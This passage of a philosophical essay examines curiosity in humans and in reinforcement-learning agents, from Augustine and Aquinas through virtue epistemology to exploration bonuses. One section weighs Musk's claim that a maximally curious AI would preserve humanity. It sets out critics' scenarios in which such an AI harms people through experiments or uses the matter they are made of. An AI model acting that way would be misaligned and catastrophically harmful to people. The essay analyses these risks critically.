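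It is hard to test whether a lucky answer leaves someone's curiosity unsatisfied, because evidence that a belief is true by luck is also evidence that it is true. If a guide tells the visitor, "You're right about the ball, but only by luck", she now knows from the guide that the ball is red. Whitcomb makes the same point about scientists. Knowledge fits these examples best, but its advantage over well-supported true belief depends on a few unusual cases.

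### Answers without explanations

A person can be certain of a truth and still have something to find out. A reader who trusts the headline about the head of UEFA may be certain that it is true without knowing who is under investigation. Inan concludes that truth, even with certainty, cannot be the ultimate goal of inquiry.

Some philosophers propose understanding instead. Pritchard's *Understanding and veritism* reports that many epistemologists take understanding to be the proper goal of inquiry, so having the correct answer is not enough. Kvanvig also moved toward this view, and his *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding* (2013) connects curiosity with understanding.

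This standard is too high for the ball example. Once the visitor has seen that the ball is red, she may not care why it is, and if she does, that is a new question. Similarly, when the assistant tells her the lamp's rule, that satisfies her curiosity about the rule but not about why the lamp follows it. If we treat these as separate questions, knowledge still seems to be enough to satisfy curiosity.

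"Why" questions are harder. Suppose a child asks why rust is red, and a chemist says it is because of how iron oxide absorbs light. The child can repeat this and, since the chemist is reliable, arguably knows that it is the reason. But if she doesn't know what iron oxide is or how absorbing light could make something red, she will probably still be puzzled, because she wanted to understand why rust is red and remembering a correct sentence doesn't give her that understanding.

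People ask "why" about very few of the things they can't explain. Hardly anyone wonders why a particular tree is 57 feet tall, unless perhaps they thought that trees of that species never grew above 50. Liquin and Lombrozo investigated what makes people want an explanation in three studies with 867 participants, reported in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*. They collected questions people had asked on the internet. Participants rated how curious they were about the answers, chose some answers to see, or made other judgments, such as whether an answer would teach them something new, reveal a general pattern or be useful later, and whether the question was about something surprising.

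The best predictors of curiosity were how much people expected to learn and how useful they expected the answer to be. Surprise, novelty and gaps in knowledge also predicted curiosity, but did not explain the effect of these expectations. The predictors fell into three groups: learning about the thing itself, learning something that would apply elsewhere, and how the thing fitted with existing beliefs. Liquin and Lombrozo found the same groups across different sets of questions that asked for explanations, but not for questions about facts.

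These results concern what people expect from an answer, not whether it satisfies them, and someone who is already curious may persuade herself that the answer will be useful. Still, people who hope to learn something that applies elsewhere would probably not be satisfied with a sentence they could only repeat. What satisfies curiosity seems to depend on the question, and some questions seem to require understanding.

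### Carruthers on belief and knowledge

Nagel points out that Carruthers's *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* gives two different answers about what curiosity is for. In one passage, curiosity achieves its adaptive purpose when the agent comes to "know some fact that answers the question". In another, its adaptive function is the acquisition of a belief that answers the question, which also removes and rewards curiosity.

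Nagel considers reconciling the passages by saying that curiosity's function is to produce knowledge, although mere belief often ends it. This would fit the visitor who trusts the false note. But in the second passage, belief is also curiosity's function, and "blue" answers the question about the ball just as much as "red" does. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* treats knowledge as curiosity's function and as what satisfies and ends it. The example of the false note suggests that this is right about the function but too strict about what ends curiosity.

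### Nagel's argument from surprise

Nagel's own argument is meant to show that curiosity aims at knowledge even in animals that can't reflect on what they know. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Surprise rewards a curious animal, so the animal learns to do things that lead to surprise.
2. Animals learn by correcting their prediction errors, so a surprised animal usually gains knowledge.
3. A bodily signal can be a *proxy* for something else, its target, as the signals behind thirst are for the body's balance of fluids.
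4. Animals need to gain knowledge quickly, and rewarding surprise helps them do so. Natural selection therefore favours this reward, with surprise as the proxy and knowledge as the target.
5. So curiosity aims at knowledge.

There is some evidence for the first four steps. Animals release dopamine, a chemical crucial to learning, in response to all kinds of surprising experiences, not just surprising rewards. The standard model of conditioning implies that animals learn only when something violates their expectations. An illusion can surprise an animal and leave it with a false belief without changing what curiosity is for, just as some diseases disrupt thirst without changing what thirst is for. Exploration can also prepare an animal for danger. When researchers chased rats with a noisy remote-controlled car, only rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels found the hidden way out within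 three minutes. This experiment shows that earlier exploration was valuable, but not that surprise motivated it.

The argument is weakest where it connects surprise to knowledge. Nagel says that a screen of white noise is unsurprising because we have no particular expectations about the next frame. But a visitor who has no idea whether the ball is red or blue has no particular expectation either, and she gains knowledge when she opens the box. By the programmer's measure, the box carries 1 bit of surprise, but the noisy screen carries far more. Nagel can fairly reply that a proxy only has to be right often enough, but then surprise is a rougher guide to knowledge than the argument may suggest.

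A further question is why curiosity should aim at knowledge rather than successful prediction. For Nagel, knowledge is a *factive* mental state, which a creature can be in only if the state's content is true. Her example of how learning could produce such a state is AlphaZero, a chess program that received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Early in training, it might have won by luck with a poor ranking of moves. Over millions of games, that ranking would also have led to losses, and learning would have corrected it. If the trained program ranks one move highest in a familiar kind of position, it does so because that move is best. Nagel thinks this is knowledge, because the truth of the ranking explains why the program keeps it.

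In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers denies that cognitive science has any place for a mental state that is correct by nature. In his view, the mind contains representations, and whether one is correct depends on its relation to the world. Nagel's argument could survive this objection. A key has the function of opening a lock, even though whether it fits depends on the lock, and curiosity could similarly have the function of producing representations that fit the world. But then the argument no longer favours knowledge over an animal's reliably formed true beliefs.

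### Whether the argument covers a bonus-driven agent

Nagel writes about artificial agents as if they had mental states. She says she does this for simplicity, following a common practice in reinforcement learning, and that readers who disagree can treat the agents as useful models of minds. In her lecture, she goes further, saying that these agents "really do gain knowledge, in the epistemologist's sense of the word".

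Even if bonus-driven agents gain knowledge, they may not be curious. AlphaZero gained a great deal of knowledge, but Nagel calls it "completely incurious" because it was rewarded only for the results of games. On her account, a bonus-driven agent is curious only if its bonus targets knowledge.

Training doesn't obviously give the bonus a target. In the usual setup, training changes the agent's policy and world model but not the formula for the bonus. Ancestors whose curiosity brought them knowledge may have had more offspring, but nothing similar happens to the formula while a single agent learns. Nagel mentions a theory by the philosopher Cameron Buckner on which a representation's content is what it would come to indicate if learning kept improving it. This could explain how a world model comes to represent the lamp, but it doesn't give the bonus a target, because learning doesn't revise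 the bonus formula.

A designer could supply the missing selection by trying many bonuses in many environments and keeping the ones whose agents learned the most. There would be good reason to say that a bonus selected this way has the function of producing knowledge. Pathak and colleagues did a little of this by hand when they stopped rewarding errors about single pixels, so that their agent would not get stuck watching leaves move.

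The coin machine doesn't refute this claim by itself. The function of thirst is still hydration when a sailor is surrounded by seawater, even though drinking it would dehydrate him further. Similarly, a bonus could keep its function in a room where it fails, if designers chose it because it led to knowledge elsewhere. But if an agent has only ever been at a coin machine, and nobody chose its bonus for its effects elsewhere, the bonus has no such history to give it that function.

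### A better model without an answer

A world model can improve without answering the question someone is curious about. Suppose that half of all sealed boxes contain a red ball and half contain a blue one, but an agent's early experience has led its model to give red a probability of 0.9 for every box. The model's squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 when the ball is red and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is blue, or 0.41 on average. After the agent opens many more boxes, the model gives red a probability of 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 whichever colour the ball is.

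The model has improved, but the ball in the next box happens to be red, so the error for that box has risen from 0.01 to 0.25. The agent has learned what share of the balls are red, but that doesn't answer the question of what color the next ball is. Similarly, an agent at the coin machine can learn that the coin is fair without ever learning how the next flip will land.

Training a large neural network may improve its model without answering any question that someone could have asked. For example, training might adjust thousands of weights and make the predicted screens of a video game slightly more accurate everywhere.

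A model with low prediction error can also be false. Suppose one visitor thinks a counter inside the lamp turns it on at every third press, while another thinks an assistant behind the wall does it. They predict the light equally well, but at most one of them is right. Nagel expects learning to correct errors in a model because they get in the way of reward. But learning can correct only errors that affect what the agent observes or the reward it receives, and a mistake about the counter might never affect either.

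A person who was curious about how the lamp worked would still have a reason to unscrew its casing after she had learned the rule. So would a planner that sought information gain, if it gave the counter and the assistant a probability of 0.5 each as explanations. Although it already predicted the light perfectly, it would expect to gain 1 bit from looking inside and 0 bits from another press.

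## Good and bad curiosity, and what is worth knowing

A planner that unscrews the lamp's casing for an expected gain of 1 bit of information would instead count the specks of dust on the table if the expected gain from counting were 2 bits. A person who made the same choice might be very curious, but few people would admire her for it. Whether curiosity deserves admiration is an old question, and early Christian writers mostly thought it didn't.

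### The lust of the eyes

In *The Confessions*, written around 400, Augustine describes curiosity as a temptation that passes for learning. He calls it "the lust of the eyes", though it can work through any of the senses. He distinguishes it from the desire for pleasure, because people who want pleasure look for beautiful sights and sweet smells, while curious people will crowd round a mangled corpse that makes them turn pale. He thinks the same longing is behind theatre shows, magic, and the study of nature by people who "desire nothing but to know".

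Augustine admits that he still gives in to curiosity. If he rides past a dog chasing a hare, the chase can distract him from a serious thought, and at home he stops to watch a lizard catching flies. He then praises God for such creatures, but he concedes that he didn't start watching for that reason.

Haziza's definition of curiosity includes an intrinsic desire to know. Augustine objects to curiosity largely because the curious want knowledge only for its own sake, whereas he thinks knowledge ought to lead to God.

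Thomas Aquinas gave the vice, *curiositas* in Latin, a more systematic treatment in the thirteenth century. In the text translated as New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity*, he holds that knowing the truth is good in itself, but that the desire for it can go wrong. Someone may study in order to feel proud or to commit a sin. Even without such a motive, the desire can be disordered in four ways:

- A less useful study draws someone away from one that is her duty, as when priests read plays instead of the gospels.
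- She learns from a forbidden source, such as demons who claim to foretell the future.
- She studies created things without directing that knowledge towards God.
- She takes on questions beyond her ability and so falls into error.

Aquinas counts the opposite virtue, *studiousness*, as part of temperance because it moderates the appetite for knowledge (Catholic Treasury Network, *Studiousness*).

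The third fault makes sense only to someone who shares Aquinas's religion, but the others depend on it less. A doctor commits the first if she reads about chess openings when she should be reading a patient's notes. Aquinas also allows people to look into their neighbours' conduct to help or learn from them, but not to look down on them.

### What a virtuously curious person is like

Curiosity's reputation has since improved. *The Moral Psychology of Curiosity* (Inan, Watson and colleagues, 2018) collects essays on curiosity's history, psychology and place in education. In one of them, *Confucianism, Curiosity, and Moral Self-Cultivation* (2018), Ian James Kidd argues that the Confucian ideal of a love of learning also presupposes that curiosity is a virtue.

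Many philosophers now count curiosity among the *intellectual virtues*, the lasting character traits that make someone a good thinker and learner. Baehr, in *Cultivating Good Minds*, calls it the fundamental motivating virtue because it drives people to explore, but he allows that some ways of being curious are not admirable.

Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, sets three conditions for virtuous curiosity. The person is characteristically motivated to acquire knowledge or something similar, she lacks that knowledge or believes she lacks it, and the knowledge is worthwhile. Watson treats *inquisitiveness* as a special form of this virtue that also requires skill in asking questions. An inquisitive person has to judge what, whom, when, where and how to ask. A visitor who wants to know the lamp's rule could ask an excellent question and still learn nothing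 if she asks someone who has never seen the lamp.

Ross, in *The Virtue of Curiosity*, says more about how curiosity can go wrong. He thinks it has to be:

- *Discerning.* An obsession with football transfers is less admirable than the same degree of curiosity about a fundamental question in science. A history student who cares about dates but never about causes also falls short.
- *Exacting.* A student asks why Germany had hyperinflation in the early 1920s, and someone tells her that the government adopted imprudent economic policies. This is true, but she shouldn't be satisfied with it. Nor should she spend years trying to build a perpetual motion machine.
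- *Timely.* An academic whose curiosity about new ideas stops her from ever finishing a project is curious about good things at the wrong time.

Aquinas would recognise most of this list, but Ross disagrees with Augustine about motive. Ross holds that curiosity is virtuous to the extent that it comes from valuing knowledge and understanding for themselves. He imagines Clement, a scientist who follows every new controversy because he wants influence and recognition. When a rival solves a puzzle, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in learning the answer. Ross thinks Clement is really curious but not virtuously so. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds instead that a motive for knowledge can support a virtue even if it derives from a desire for power.

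Clement's bitterness makes Ross's case look easier than it is. If Clement had enjoyed learning the answer, it would be harder to say that ambition spoiled his curiosity merely by prompting it. Ross partly allows for this by treating virtue as a matter of degree, since most people have mixed motives.

A person also doesn't need high-minded thoughts to meet Ross's requirement. A hiker who wonders what causes earthquakes may say only that he likes to know why things are the way they are. Ross thinks this is enough to show that the hiker appreciates what makes geology worth studying.

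Ross doesn't require curious people to succeed, because we can judge someone's curiosity before she has investigated anything. Baehr takes a related position in an interview with Philosophy News, saying that intellectual virtues involve inquiring in ways that one has *reason to believe* will help in reaching the truth. On either view, a careful researcher can be virtuously curious even if her instruments are faulty without her knowing it.

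Whether curiosity is good also depends on other people's interests. In *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies say that curiosity can fail to be a virtue when it uses inappropriate means. Reading a friend's diary would be an example, even if the contents were worth knowing. Stewart-Rozema (2019), in *Careful Curiosity*, argues that the best form of curiosity must at least not conflict with care for others, and mentions gossip and the colonial habit of treating people as exotic as examples of curiosity that conflicts with such care.

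### Fifty-three specks of dust

Watson, with "worthwhile", and Ross, with "discerning", both assume that some answers are more worth having than others. The *problem of significance* is to explain why. Someone who spends her life counting blades of grass may learn as many truths as a scientist, so the number of truths can't explain why the science seems more worthwhile.

Some philosophers think that every truth has some value. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, attributes to Kvanvig and Michael Lynch the principle that it is always good, other things being equal, to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. They accept that people have better things to do than learn trivia, but on their view a person with unlimited time would have some reason to learn it all.

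Grimm replies with the example of a library desk with 53 specks of dust and a sheet of paper lying face down on it. Many people would turn over the paper, but hardly anyone would count the dust. If curiosity were a general interest in truth, people should be curious about the dust too. He suggests that people turn over the paper because they hope to return it to its owner, or because they are nosy. Unlimited time wouldn't make the dust worth counting, he argues, because an immortal life in which counting it seemed worthwhile would be dreary. He says much the same about spending an evening memorising the Topeka, Kansas phone book.

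Whitcomb has the opposite intuition about a similar case. He thinks a true belief about the number of grains of sand on Earth would be better than a false one, even for someone with no interest in the number. Grimm could accept this, because a right answer can be better than a wrong one even if the question isn't worth asking. But Grimm's example is harder to reconcile with Whitcomb's further claim that someone who knew every truth unconnected with her curiosity would be better off, as far as knowledge goes, than someone who knew none of them.

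### What makes a question worth asking

Perhaps a truth is significant for someone if it answers a question she is curious about. Whitcomb objects that people usually stop being curious once they know the answer, so this view would make almost everything a person knows trivial for her. Counting her *past* curiosity avoids this problem, but then we need to decide how far back to go and how to combine interests that changed over time.

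Another option is to ask what she would be curious about if she were better informed. But if she knew all the empirical facts, she would typically no longer be curious about them, so they would all count as trivial. Alvin Goldman's theory of the value of true belief suggests a more modest version, which counts questions she would become curious about if she learned certain further facts. Whitcomb's counterexample to Goldman is a religious person whom no new knowledge could make curious about whether God exists, even though a true belief about that would still be valuable.

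Whitcomb finds a proposal by the philosopher Philip Kitcher more promising. On this account, a truth is significant for someone if it answers a question she is curious about or is *relevant* to such an answer. If she wonders how a seed becomes a plant, the role of genes in development is significant because it is part of the answer, and facts about DNA are significant because they are relevant to genes. Truths she has never thought about can therefore be significant for her.

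As Whitcomb says, the proposal needs an account of relevance. It also gives no grounds for criticising the curiosity it starts from. For a football fan, the details of a player's medical examination would be significant because they bear on a transfer, but Ross objected to being so interested in transfers in the first place. A defender of the proposal could start from what people in general are curious about, but celebrity gossip might then count as significant.

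Ross suggests that some inquiries are more *fertile*, meaning that a person comes to know or understand more by pursuing them. He admits that nobody has a good way to measure this, since a football fan may learn a vast number of facts. Whitcomb also mentions theories that tie significance to well-being or a flourishing life. These theories easily explain why medicine matters, but less easily why questions about distant galaxies do.

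### One bit each

Suppose there was a fire in the room last year. Faulty wiring and a candle are equally likely causes, and a report in a drawer identifies which it was. Reading the report for the first time gives 1 bit of surprise, 1 bit of information gain and a count bonus of 1. Opening the sealed box for the first time gives the same values, even though the colour of the ball matters to nobody and the cause of the fire might matter to everyone who uses the building.

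Trivial questions can even score higher. If the number of specks on the table is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 64, counting them yields 6 bits. Learning a random seven-digit phone number yields about 23.

Compression progress matches Ross's fertility only in part. It gives no reward for the phone book, as a measure of fertility should. But it rewards an agent for learning the lamp's rule and not for learning the cause of the fire, unless that cause also explains something else, such as flickering lights.

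In The Gradient's *Artificial Curiosity as Moral Virtue*, Syed Hussain Ather suggests that artificial agents could develop a curiosity comparable to the human virtue, and he offers information gain as a way to reward it. One reason to doubt this is that an agent rewarded only for information gain would be neither discerning nor timely in its curiosity. It would seek out the trivial facts in a phone book, and would do so just as readily if the building were on fire.

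### Adding significance to a bonus

Designers can narrow what the bonus applies to, as Pathak and colleagues did by training their agent's features on its own actions. This is too narrow as a test of significance. The training could push the agent to keep information about the coin machine, which it can affect, but not about the stars or last year's fire, which it can't.

A designer could instead weight information by its usefulness. Suppose the agent must either repair the wiring or ban candles, and the right choice earns 1 while the wrong one earns 0. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, and reading the report first earns 1, so the report is worth 0.5. Information about the ball or the dust is worth 0. This measure correctly favors information about the fire, though the agent now wants that information as a means. But Goldman points out that people are fascinated by what killed the dinosaurs,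 although the answer would make no practical difference to their lives and so would be worth nothing by this measure.

A bonus based on Kitcher's idea could start from a chosen question and reward whatever bears on it. Suppose the question is what caused the fire, and a particular fuse would have blown in 90% of wiring fires but only 10% of candle fires. Checking the fuse reduces the agent's uncertainty about the cause from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the agent earns a bonus of 0.53, while opening the box earns 0. The agent can become interested in fuses without anyone having listed them, but the designer still has to choose the first question.

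Language models could help with that choice, because they have learned about what people find interesting from a great deal of text. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues used one to choose practice tasks for a reinforcement-learning agent. The system favoured tasks on which the agent was making progress, and screened out those the language model classified as boring given what the agent could already do. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses language models to write the code for new tasks.

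These results show that human judgments of interest can make exploration more productive. They don't show that the judgments are right about what is worth knowing, since the text also reflects people's interest in trivial subjects such as football transfers. The interest also belongs to the language model rather than the agent, which practises what the model selects, much as a pupil follows a syllabus.

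### Would a curious AI preserve humanity?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one that tried to understand the universe. He expected it to favour humanity's survival because a universe with people in it is much more interesting than one without them.

The argument is better than it may sound, because people keep producing new languages, theories and works of art, so a curious observer would not soon run out of things to learn about them. Killing them would also be irreversible, which gives an observer that doesn't yet know what it might want to ask a good reason not to do it.

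The writer Scott Alexander replies in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, and that this is seldom good for the flies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), object that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires its makers intend. They add that even an AI that wanted to understand the universe could find more efficient uses for the matter people are made of.

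None of the standard bonuses supports Musk's conclusion. For an agent rewarded for prediction error, people would compete as a source of reward with coin-flipping machines, which take fewer resources to run. An agent rewarded for information gain might learn more from experiments that harmed people than from leaving them alone, and it would lose interest in whatever it had finished learning. An agent rewarded for compression progress could keep working on records of human history after the people were gone.

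Musk's argument that a curious AI would be safe works only if the AI shares human judgments about what is interesting. Bonuses measured in bits leave those judgments out. The AI's interest in people must also include some concern for how they fare, because interest can exist without concern, as it did in the crowd Augustine describes looking at a corpse. Curiosity that included this concern would be close to the kind Stewart-Rozema describes, which is limited by care for others, and the AI would be safe largely because it cared.

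## Curiosity for its own sake and curiosity installed for a purpose

An AI could study people closely without being curious about them, if knowing how they behave helped it get something else. Information-seeking is *instrumental* when the seeker wants the information as a means to some other end, and *intrinsic* when she wants it at least partly for itself. One act can be both, since a visitor who opens the sealed box to win a bet may also want to see the ball.

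### What a look is worth

Suppose that naming the ball's colour correctly earns 10 and a wrong guess earns 0. Guessing earns 5 on average and looking first earns 10, so a look, like the report on last year's fire, is worth half the prize. This 5 is the *value of information*, and an agent with no curiosity will give up as much as 5 for a look, but nothing if the bet is cancelled.

This value depends on the stakes and on what the agent already believes. If the agent gives red a probability of 0.9, guessing is worth 9 and a look is worth 1. If the prize rises to 100, the look is worth 10, although it still provides 0.47 bits.

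Information can also be worth nothing. Suppose this agent could see a blurred photograph of the ball, which has a 20% chance of lowering the agent's probability for red to 0.6 and an 80% chance of raising it to 0.975. The agent will say "red" either way, so the photograph can't improve its answer. But the expected information gain is about 0.14 bits, so an agent with an information-gain bonus would want to see the photograph, and a curious person might too.

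### Exploring only as far as it pays

An ideal planner can look curious for a while. Imagine that one button pays 5 at every press, and that a new button beside it pays either 8 at every press or nothing, with equal probability. The first press of the new button brings 4 on average, which is 1 less than the old button pays. If the new button turns out to pay 8, however, the planner gains 3 on every later press. With *n* presses left, trying the new button first is better than never trying it by an average of

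1.5*n* − 2.5

With ten presses left, the advantage of trying the new button is 12.5. With one press left, it is −1, so the planner doesn't try it. Someone who watched only the beginning might call the planner curious, but the kind of button matters to its choices only because of the payments.

A learner can also gain a great deal of knowledge without curiosity. AlphaZero, a chess program rewarded only for the results of its games, did so. Nagel points out that chess suits such a learner because the whole board is visible and games average about forty moves a side, so the program soon gets feedback on its play. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, is better than any human at chess and at many Atari games, but it scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training.

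An ideal planner might do better there because it would start with sensible expectations about what keys and doors are for. A learning program has to acquire those expectations, and if it learns only from the score, it learns very little in a game where it never scores.

### Behaving curiously without being curious

Nate Soares argues that a mind can get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. He compares curiosity with the instinct to survive. A robot sent to fetch coffee may avoid trucks without fearing death, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it. An AI with difficult goals has to notice when something surprises or confuses it and investigate until it finds an explanation. People do this out of curiosity, but an AI could do it because explanations are useful. Soares allows that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive, but he argues that its need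 to investigate doesn't show that it will care about finding things out as an end in itself.

The planner with the two buttons suggests that Soares is right about this, but it remains unclear which kind of AI will result from training. One reply to Soares is that a superintelligent AI could work out when to investigate, but it has to become superintelligent first. Rewarding a less capable system for exploring is an effective way to improve it, so the AI may already have a drive to explore by the time it could manage without one. MuZero's failure gives this reply some support. But developers can also train an AI on records of what people have found out, and it may then need to explore much less.

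Another response, which goes further than Soares does, is that curiosity benefits a creature only if its surroundings contain something unpredictable that it can learn, and it remembers what it learns and lives long enough to use it. Each generation of animals also has to learn from scratch, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot.

A group of robots could even explore without any of them being curious. Suppose a hundred robots face boxes that all contain balls of the same colour. Half act as if they are certain the balls are red, half as if they are certain the balls are blue, and they pool the results. The group learns the colour, although every robot behaved as if it had no interest in checking.

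It is uncertain whether advanced AI systems will value finding things out for its own sake. Bonus-driven agents differ because their designers directly build in a reward for exploring.

### The designer's purpose and the agent's end

Designers usually add that reward to improve an agent's score at some task. The agent's curiosity may therefore seem instrumental, and so not curiosity on Haziza's definition, which requires an intrinsic desire.

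The purpose that explains why someone has a desire need not be part of what they want. Suppose a father takes his daughter to a museum because he hopes it will improve her marks, and she becomes fascinated by fossils. His reason doesn't make her fascination a means to better marks. Similarly, human curiosity presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, but hardly anyone reads about fossils for either purpose.

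Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) formalize this difference in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A *fitness function* scores an agent's whole life, as evolution or a designer might, while a separate *reward function* produces the signal the agent learns from. The researchers then search for the reward function whose agents achieve the highest fitness.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a grid of 6 by 6 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box can contain food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version gave the agent:

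- 0.5 or 0.3 when it had just eaten, depending on whether both boxes were open or only one;
- −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half-open, which happens just after the agent opens it;
- −0.05 whenever else it was hungry.

Opening an empty box was therefore 0.04 better than wandering about. The agents played with the boxes during the first half of their lives and learned the way to them, so they could start eating as soon as food appeared. They ate more in total than agents whose reward depended only on eating. Some other reward functions encouraged even more box-opening, but agents with those functions didn't take the time to eat.

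During the first 10,000 steps these agents had never eaten, so they can't have been opening boxes as a means to food. Getting food was the purpose of the search that selected their reward. This is good evidence that something can be an end for an agent while serving a further purpose for whoever or whatever shaped the agent. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the agents are rewarded for a half-open box however well they know the boxes. Their motivation is closer to a fondness for opening boxes than to a wish to find out what is inside.

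Barto, one of the researchers, concludes that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Eating contributes to reproduction fairly directly, while play contributes less directly and less certainly. He compares this to the difference between applied and basic research, which can be hard to tell apart from what the researchers are doing alone.

His continuum measures how directly a reward contributes to evolutionary success. Within the agent, the rewards for eating and for opening boxes have the same status because both are *primary*, meaning they are built in and don't depend on a learned link with another reward. We can still ask whether an agent seeks information only because it leads to something else the agent values.

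The reward theory of desire implies that rewards can give an agent ends. If that is right, whether an agent is curious for its own sake depends on how the bonus works. An ordinary bonus can outweigh the task reward, so the agent will sometimes sacrifice points to explore. A shaping reward gives the agent no lasting preference for finding things out, so its curiosity seems merely instrumental.

### Which bonus serves which purpose

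A designer with a purpose in mind still has to choose a bonus. Gruaz and colleagues compared six in simulated environments of 100 places, most of them grouped into four rooms. Three of the bonuses were for novelty, surprise and information gain. The others were:

- *empowerment*, which rewards places that offer many options with predictable results;
- the *maximum occupancy principle*, which rewards unlikely outcomes and varied actions;
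- *successor-predecessor exploration*, which rewards places that are rarely visited or hard to reach from elsewhere.

Some environments had a trap room with many entrances. Others had a room with exits to distant places, or a room that made the agent's moves partly random. Another class of environments combined all three features, and a plain class had none. The researchers scored the agents on three aims and then, in separate tests, on how quickly they reached a task reward.

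| Aim | Matching test with a task reward | Bonus that usually did best |
|---|---|---|
| Discover every place | Find a reward that is there from the start | Information gain |
| Build an accurate model | Reach a reward whose location is announced after 2,000 steps | Information gain |
| Visit all places evenly | Find a reward that appears unannounced after 2,000 steps | Novelty |

The exceptions depended on the layout. Where one room was a trap, novelty was better for discovering places, because agents seeking surprise or information gain kept falling in as they tried every action. Novelty did badly where paths branched a lot, because an agent that favors new places over untried actions can miss whole branches. Agents seeking empowerment did poorly throughout, since they hadn't yet learned what unexplored places offered and stayed where they were.

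A mixture of information gain and novelty came close to the best result for every aim in 135 further classes of environment. Gruaz and colleagues gave their agents perfect memory and let them plan with their learned models, so the ranking may differ for agents with fewer resources.

These results also show why an agent's goal can't be inferred from its designer's purpose. Two designers who both want their agents to find a task reward quickly might reasonably choose different bonuses, one for novelty and one for learning, because they expect the reward to appear at different times.

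### When the bonus is gone

In the test with an announced reward, the agents stop exploring after 2,000 steps and pursue only the task reward. They keep the map they built, but they are no longer curious, because nothing in them still favours finding out more.

Other agents go on exploring. Suppose engineers finish training an agent, delete the module that calculates its bonus and freeze its policy. If the policy alone selects the actions, the agent will behave exactly as before, because a frozen policy doesn't respond to rewards. If the engineers delete the module but leave learning switched on, the agent gradually stops opening boxes because doing so no longer earns a bonus. Pavlov's dogs similarly stopped salivating at a metronome when meat no longer followed it, a process called *extinction*. Barto reports that animals' interest in exploring doesn't fade like this, which is one reason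 most psychologists stopped treating it as a by-product of hunger and other bodily needs.

The frozen agent may retain only a habit, such as reaching for the lid of any closed box it sees. It may also retain a standing interest, which depends on what the agent doesn't know. A policy with a memory, trained in many different rooms, might learn to keep track of what it hasn't yet seen, investigate that, and then stop. Such an agent would no longer need the bonus to direct it to the unknown. It would resemble someone who began reading history because her parents paid her to and who still looks things up years after the payments stopped.

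A bonus can also drop to zero because there is nothing left to learn. Once the information-gain agents in the simulations knew their surroundings, their bonus was close to zero and they moved about almost at random. The mechanism was still intact, so a new sealed box would have attracted them, which would not have happened if the designers had set the weight of the bonus to zero.

### Which part is curious, and how to test it

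If the robot is curious, the curious subject would be the whole system that has the world model, values finding things out and acts on both. We call a person curious, not her reward neurons, and it seems right to treat the robot in the same way. The component that learns from rewards is a poor candidate because, as Barto points out, novelty and surprise depend on memories and beliefs, which can lie outside it. The bonus module is also a poor candidate because it only calculates a number.

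If engineers remove part of that system after training, what remains may not be curious, even if the larger system was curious during training.

In one experiment, researchers trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then fed some of them before a later test. Barto reports that the fed rats immediately ran more slowly, without first having to discover that food was less rewarding on a full stomach. Researchers could run a similar test on an agent, removing its ignorance by showing it the ball's colour just before it reaches the box. The table compares three kinds of agent, assuming that no habit has had time to fade.

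| Test | Planner with only a task reward | Agent with a leftover habit | Agent with a standing interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour no longer affects any reward | Leaves the box shut | Opens it | Opens it |
| The agent sees the colour beforehand | Leaves the box shut | Opens it | Leaves it shut |
| The ball is in an unfamiliar kind of container | Opens it only if the colour pays | Probably ignores it | Opens it |

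The two buttons provide another test when only one press is left. The planner stays with the old button, while an agent that values finding out might give up the expected reward of 1 to try the new button. Monkeys and pigeons similarly give up food or drink for information they can't use.

A cautious planner might also give something up for apparently useless information in case it became useful later. So before the test, researchers would have to give the agent long experience of rooms in which such information never proved useful. If the agent still gave something up for the information, cautious planning would be a much less plausible explanation.

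Researchers could find out which bonus shaped an agent by watching where it spends its time. After enough learning, the agents in Gruaz and colleagues' mixed environments spread their visits evenly if they sought novelty, and spent much of their time in the partly random room if they sought surprise. A record of the rewards would be less useful, because surprise and information gain rose and fell together, with a correlation of at least 0.87, when an agent moved at random through these environments while learning about them.
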